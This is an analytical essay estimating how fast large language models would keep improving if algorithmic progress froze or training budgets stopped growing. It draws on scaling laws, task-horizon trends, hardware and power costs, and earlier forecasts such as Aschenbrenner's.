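People who say new ideas may run out usually mean a slowdown, not a full stop. The two lead to very different results because even slow improvement compounds. Suppose a developer's budget is constant and performance per dollar grows 1.3× a year.

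| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3× | 14× |
| 1.3× (Byrnes's rate for the learning algorithm) | 1.7× | 190× |
| 3× (roughly the historical estimate) | 3.9× | 810,000× |

The table applies each gain equally at every scale, which is only a rough approximation. The last figure, which extends the historical rate for a decade, looks strange. In the middle row, better methods contribute exactly as much as cheaper chips, even at a pace most researchers would find disappointing.

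Algorithmic innovation seems very unlikely to stop completely while compute keeps getting cheaper. Half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed little enough compute for a university laboratory to afford the experiments, and cheaper compute brings more of them within reach. A slowdown is much more plausible. Large changes like the Transformer have been rare, and small refinements have together improved models less than their separate gains suggested. If budgets also stopped growing, compute for experiments would grow only as fast as its price fell, and researchers might be unable to afford tests at the scale where new improvements show up.

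## How fast LLMs would improve on cheaper compute alone

If methods stopped improving and budgets stopped growing, progress that has recently taken a little under two years would take about eleven. This estimate is based on three yearly rates: training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1×, better methods have multiplied its effect by roughly 3×, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49×. Spending on the largest training runs has therefore grown about 2.75× a year (4.1 divided by 1.49).

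### Combining the rates

A 90-fold rise in effective compute halves the reducible loss under the published scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, and it is slightly more than one GPT generation. The time it takes is

years = ln 90 ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

The table applies this formula to the rates above. The results are simple extrapolations, not anyone's published forecast.

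| What continues | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for a 90-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, budgets and methods | 12.3× | 1.8 |
| Chips and methods, with flat budgets | 4.5× | 3.0 |
| Chips and budgets, with frozen methods | 4.1× | 3.2 |
| Budgets alone, with frozen methods and no fall in the price of compute | 2.75× | 4.4 |
| Chips alone, with frozen methods and flat budgets | 1.49× | 11.3 |

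Each step of progress would take roughly three years instead of 1.8 if either methods stopped improving or budgets stopped growing. The slowdown would be much greater if both stopped, because chips account for only 16% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, compared with 40% for budgets and 44% for methods.

The 11-year figure doesn't depend on how fast methods have been improving, but that rate determines how large a slowdown the figure represents. If methods improve 1.3× a year, as Byrnes estimates, a 90-fold rise would take 2.7 years with all trends continuing, and a freeze on methods would be hard to notice while budgets kept growing. At 10× a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the rise would take 1.2 years, and the same freeze would make progress more than two and a half times slower. Genewein and colleagues use slightly different rates, which give 1.9 years with all trends continuing,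 3.4 with frozen methods, and 11.1 with flat budgets as well.

The last row depends mostly on the hardware rate. It also helps a little that, under the re-fitted scaling law, halving the reducible loss takes only 49 times the compute.

| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Years for a 49-fold rise | Years for a 90-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 41 | 47 |
| 1.2× | 21 | 25 |
| 1.3× | 15 | 17 |
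| 1.4× | 12 | 13 |
| 1.49× | 10 | 11 |

These figures assume that buyers of compute receive the whole gain from better chips, but a developer who rents may not. If rents settled 50% higher, as they did for much of 2026, and then fell at the normal rate, each date would come about one year later at 1.49× a year and a year and a half later at 1.3×. Five years without a fall in rents would lengthen an 11-year wait to 16 years. If rents never fell again, a developer whose methods and budget stayed the same would train a model of the same quality every year.

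Cheaper chips alone would also do less to spread today's abilities. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if hardware and inference methods together cut costs fourfold a year, work that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Inference methods account for most of that fourfold rate. At their hardware rate of 1.5× a year, the same work would still cost about $17 million after ten years.

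### The loss that remains after ten years

So far, each training run has used only the compute that one year's budget buys. Lu makes a more generous assumption, that compute accumulates. A developer commits the same power, time and hardware every year, these resources yield more computation each year than the last, and all of it counts towards the total. The share of the original reducible loss that remains after t years is then

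X(t) = (1 + (2^(dt) − 1) ÷ (d × ln 2))^(−κ)

where d is the number of times efficiency doubles per year and κ is the scaling exponent. The fraction inside the brackets is all the compute added over the t years, as a multiple of the starting amount.

Lu shows how to turn measured trends into values of d. Researchers found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, halved every 16 months, which makes d 0.75. The price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, which makes d 4.1. Much of both trends came from better methods, so if algorithmic innovation stopped, only the improvement from chips would continue. At 1.49× a year, that improvement makes d about 0.575.

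At that rate total compute reaches 134 times its starting level after ten years. The result depends heavily on κ.

| Scaling exponent κ | Reducible loss left, if compute accumulates | Reducible loss left, if each run uses one year's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.063 (Lu's chart) | 73% | 78% |
| 0.154 (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 47% | 54% |
| 0.178 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 42% | 49% |

Lu's 0.063 is close to the exponents researchers get when they fit the loss without a floor, so the lower rows are better guides if the floor is about 1.8. The last column is probably more realistic than the middle one. Accumulation applies to a developer who keeps training one model for ten years, but a model of fixed size would stop improving long before then, and developers usually start again with a larger one.

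Some of the projected improvement comes from accumulating compute over time rather than from better chips. If efficiency never improved, Lu's cumulative total would still grow 11-fold in ten years, and with κ at 0.154, only 69% of the reducible loss would remain. Cheaper computation accounts for the further drop from 69% to 47%.

### What that means for the length of tasks

How much halving the reducible loss helps a user is harder to interpret than a change in time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR found that the 50% horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work out how that trend would change if compute grew more slowly.

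Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better methods, so A × C is effective compute. In the second equation, which comes from the economics of research, methods improve faster when researchers have more experimental compute (E). If b is positive, each further percentage gain gets harder to find as methods improve.

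The derivation has three steps.

1. The growth rate of the horizon equals ε times the sum of the growth rates of C and A. Here ε is the elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
2. When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times the growth rate of E. If methods improved faster than that, new ideas would become harder to find more quickly than extra experiments could compensate.
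3. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the horizon grows at rate ε × (1 + λ/b) × g.

The horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates between 2018 and 2025. In the model, this is possible only if ε also stayed constant, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's developer used nearly the same methods at several sizes, so differences in horizon within a family should come from compute. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic axes, a single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the variation within each model-benchmark group. This rose to 95% when they corrected for Meta having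 trained every size of Llama on the same text.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, and the line flattens slightly at the top. The paper describes the result as consistent with the theory but not decisive.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projection, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. An LLM that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone would come seven years late. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. When the researchers let ε decline, as the flattening suggests it might, even the one-week milestone at 50% reliability was delayed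 by seven years instead of two.

In this forecast, methods still improve, only more slowly. If they stopped improving, λ/b would be zero and the horizon would grow at just ε × g. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b at OpenAI.

| Budgets | Methods | Yearly growth in compute | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | Improving | 4.1× | 7 months |
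| Growing | Frozen | 4.1× | 13 months |
| Flat | Improving | 1.49× | 2 years |
| Flat | Frozen | 1.49× | 3.8 years |
| Flat | Frozen | 1.3× | 5.8 years |

The first row matches METR's measured trend, which is mildly reassuring because the elasticity comes from different models. In the fourth row, a 10-hour horizon would grow to about 60 hours in ten years. The same sixfold growth took about a year and a half on the 2019 to 2025 trend.

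A freeze would also free the compute that developers now spend looking for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one check that training takes only a tenth of research compute. A developer that moved all of its research compute into training could then lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold, the same gain as from nearly six years of cheaper chips. It could do this only once, and large runs would still need some experiments to choose their settings.

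A theoretical argument gives a much lower elasticity. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) consider a task made of many independent steps, where a single error ruins the whole task. The length of task a model can complete, its horizon, is then inversely proportional to its error rate per step. If that error rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the horizon takes 90 times as much compute. With the measured elasticity of 0.454, the same increase in compute would make the horizon almost eight times as long. Models can notice and correct their mistakes in real tasks, so the measured figure is probably closer to the truth. But if the simple theory were right, the horizon would take 11 years to double with a flat budget and unchanged methods.

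Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out several things that could change these numbers. It treats experimental compute as the only input to better methods, so it rules out the possibility that AI researchers could improve software rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers as an input makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The model also doesn't account separately for inference compute, though a developer could lengthen the horizon by letting an LLM work longer on each task. The elasticity is based on Llama and Qwen models that came before most developers had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, so the returns for current models could be higher or lower.

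### How long budgets can carry the load

If methods stopped improving, models would advance one step every three years with growing budgets and one every 11 years without them. But spending that grows 2.75× a year soon becomes implausibly large. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $8 billion in two years, $57 billion in four and over $1 trillion in seven.

The hardware would become unaffordable sooner than the run itself, because developers have to buy or rent far more equipment than one run uses up. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware would have cost $800 million to buy, 20 times as much as its final training run. At that ratio, a $50 billion run would require $1 trillion of hardware, and the cost of a run would grow from $1 billion to $50 billion in just under four years. Training for a whole year instead of three months would cut the ratio to about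 five, which would delay the need for $1 trillion of hardware by perhaps a year and a half.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) notes that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Several companies share that investment, and much of the capacity will serve users. If a single developer owned $500 billion of hardware and trained as OpenAI did for GPT-4, its largest run would cost about $25 billion. Spending could then grow from a $1 billion run to that level at the historical rate for a little over three years.

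Power use suggests a similar limit. Suppose a GB300 rents for $5 an hour and needs 2.1 kilowatts of data-centre power, as assumed earlier, and a run lasts 100 days.

| Cost of the run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 83,000 | 0.2 gigawatts |
| $25 billion | 2.1 million | 4.4 gigawatts |
| $1 trillion | 83 million | 175 gigawatts |

The middle row is close to what the industry was already planning. IFP, an American think tank, expects the largest clusters to need about five gigawatts by 2030, spread across several sites, if US companies carry out their plans and can get the power. According to *The AI Power Surge*, from the think tank CSIS, a new data centre can demand as much as one gigawatt of constant power, so such a cluster would need five of the largest working together. The last row is nearly three times the 60 gigawatts that S&P Global Energy thinks the world will need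 to add for AI servers by the end of 2030.

Construction time limits growth even when money is available. If each tenfold increase in cluster size takes two years to plan and build, spending on the largest runs can grow 3.2× a year, slightly faster than it has so far. If it takes three years, growth drops to about 2.2× a year, and a 90-fold rise in compute with frozen methods takes nearly four years instead of 3.2. Epoch AI researchers cited by Whitfill and colleagues expect lead times to lengthen as projects get bigger. OpenAI's projected slowdown after 2028 is consistent with this.

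Growing budgets therefore seem able to sustain the historical growth rate of training compute for three to five more years, starting from a $1 billion training run. Four years at that rate would raise compute about 280-fold. Cheaper chips would contribute only a factor of five, so progress in the first years after algorithmic innovation stopped would come mainly from spending. If budgets then grew only 5% a year, about as fast as the economy, the next 90-fold rise in compute would take ten years.

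### Two earlier forecasts of a limit

The best-known warning that compute growth would end came in 2022 from Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET. They examined the trend from 2012 to 2018, when the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5× a year, much faster than it has grown since. At the 2012–2018 pace, one run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than a year of the Apollo programme at its peak by October 2024. By the end of 2025, a run would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

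They were right. When OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the run had used roughly a twentieth of the compute that the old trend implied for that month. They also made a good estimate of GPT-4's requirements, putting them at 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, about twice the later estimates, at a cost of about $200 million. They warned that the price of computation might rise if demand exceeded supply, as rental prices for compute did in 2026.

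They were too pessimistic about engineering. They called traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, at a time when one of the biggest training runs used 4,480 chips. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 on about 25,000. Compute growth slowed to around 4× a year, which still allowed enormous increases.

In that calculation, cheaper chips postponed the end of the trend by less than a year, but they matter more at today's slower pace. If chips stopped improving and developers still wanted 4.1× as much compute every year, the $1 billion run would cost $1 trillion after about five years instead of seven.

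Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a different conclusion from the same kind of limit. In *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (2024), he described how talk in San Francisco had moved from $10 billion clusters to $100 billion and then trillion-dollar ones. He argued in an addendum, "It's this decade or bust", that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially any remote job, was most likely to arrive in the 2020s. He reasoned that spending on training could not keep rising so fast once a run cost about $1 trillion, so effective compute would grow more slowly after that.

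*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of the series, predicted that effective compute would grow by three to six orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of five. The combined rate of 12.3× a year gives 4.4 orders of magnitude over four years, well within this range. It also predicted that by 2027 a leading laboratory would be able to train a model as good as GPT-4 in a minute. Lee estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta data centre could do one GPT-4-sized run every 32 hours in December 2025, or about one every five hours with DeepSeek-V3's more efficient design. Two more years at 12.3× would cut the five hours to about two minutes. The forecast therefore looks only slightly too fast, though these times measure total capacity, since nobody could split a training run finely enough to finish it in minutes.

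Aschenbrenner's investment forecasts have also held up fairly well. According to Axios' summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he expected big technology companies to invest many hundreds of billions of dollars each. Announced investment has reached hundreds of billions in total. He expected American electricity production to grow by tens of percent by the end of the decade, and CSIS reports that demand from data centres had already reversed a six-decade decline in growth by 2024. The growth figures can't confirm his most dramatic claim, that the industry was on course for AGI by 2027, because that claim is about what that much effective compute can do.

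A large part of his forecast rested on what he called "unhobbling", new techniques that let a model use the ability it already has. In June 2024 he suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, correct themselves and think for much longer. OpenAI's o1, released later that year, showed that he was right. But a freeze on methods would end this kind of progress.

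"Bust" also seems too strong a word for what would happen if only budgets stopped growing. Chips and methods would still improve, so each 90-fold step would take 3.0 years instead of 1.8. Progress would slow as sharply as the slogan suggests only if new methods stopped appearing at about the same time.

### Whether developers with fixed budgets can catch up

A flat budget looks less discouraging if it is enough to approach the best models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that eventually it will be. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a frontier developer who starts at the same level and spends 3.57× more every year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4× a year) and better methods (2.8×). The gap between their losses is

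gap = K × C_meek^(−α) − K × C_frontier^(−α)

with α = 0.155, a scaling exponent for compute close to the ones above. At first the frontier developer pulls away. But both reducible losses shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close, however much more the frontier developer spends. It is widest after

ln(ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) ÷ ln(g_h × g_a)) ÷ (α × ln g_i) years

where g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly gains from hardware, algorithms and investment.

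With the original argument's inputs, the gap between the two developers peaks after 3.3 years, at about 24% of the reducible loss they both started with. If algorithmic innovation stops, g_a is 1, and the gap peaks after 7.9 years, at 52%. The meek developer would still catch up eventually, but more than half of the help it got in the original argument came from shared improvements in methods.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute explains most of the performance of frontier models, and that its share rose from 77% to 88%. The compute small models needed to reach a much lower level of performance fell 50-fold, which small developers achieved through better methods or data rather than cheaper chips.

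The direct evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. But prices also reflect competition and better inference methods. When the researchers compared models with similar numbers of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

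They also doubt that their argument applies to models that learn from reinforcement or from data they generate. A model that imitates a fixed body of human text has a limited amount left to learn, but one that practises against tests or opponents might keep learning new skills.

In their follow-up, Fogelson and colleagues show that the result depends on how one measures ability. The gap always closes eventually if the measure has an upper limit, as a benchmark score does. Without a limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Their proof requires only that the poorer developer's available compute keeps growing exponentially, so it holds even if algorithms stop improving, as long as chips keep getting cheaper.

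They give the example of two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in between. For her, a cheap model will eventually be nearly as good as the best one, since neither can succeed more than 100% of the time. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task. If the length of task an agent can complete, its horizon, follows the power law that Whitfill and colleagues found, the frontier developer's lead would grow by 58% a year as long as its budget grew 2.75× a year. Once that budget stopped growing, the ratio between the two models' horizons would stay constant, and cheaper chips would lengthen both at the same slow rate.
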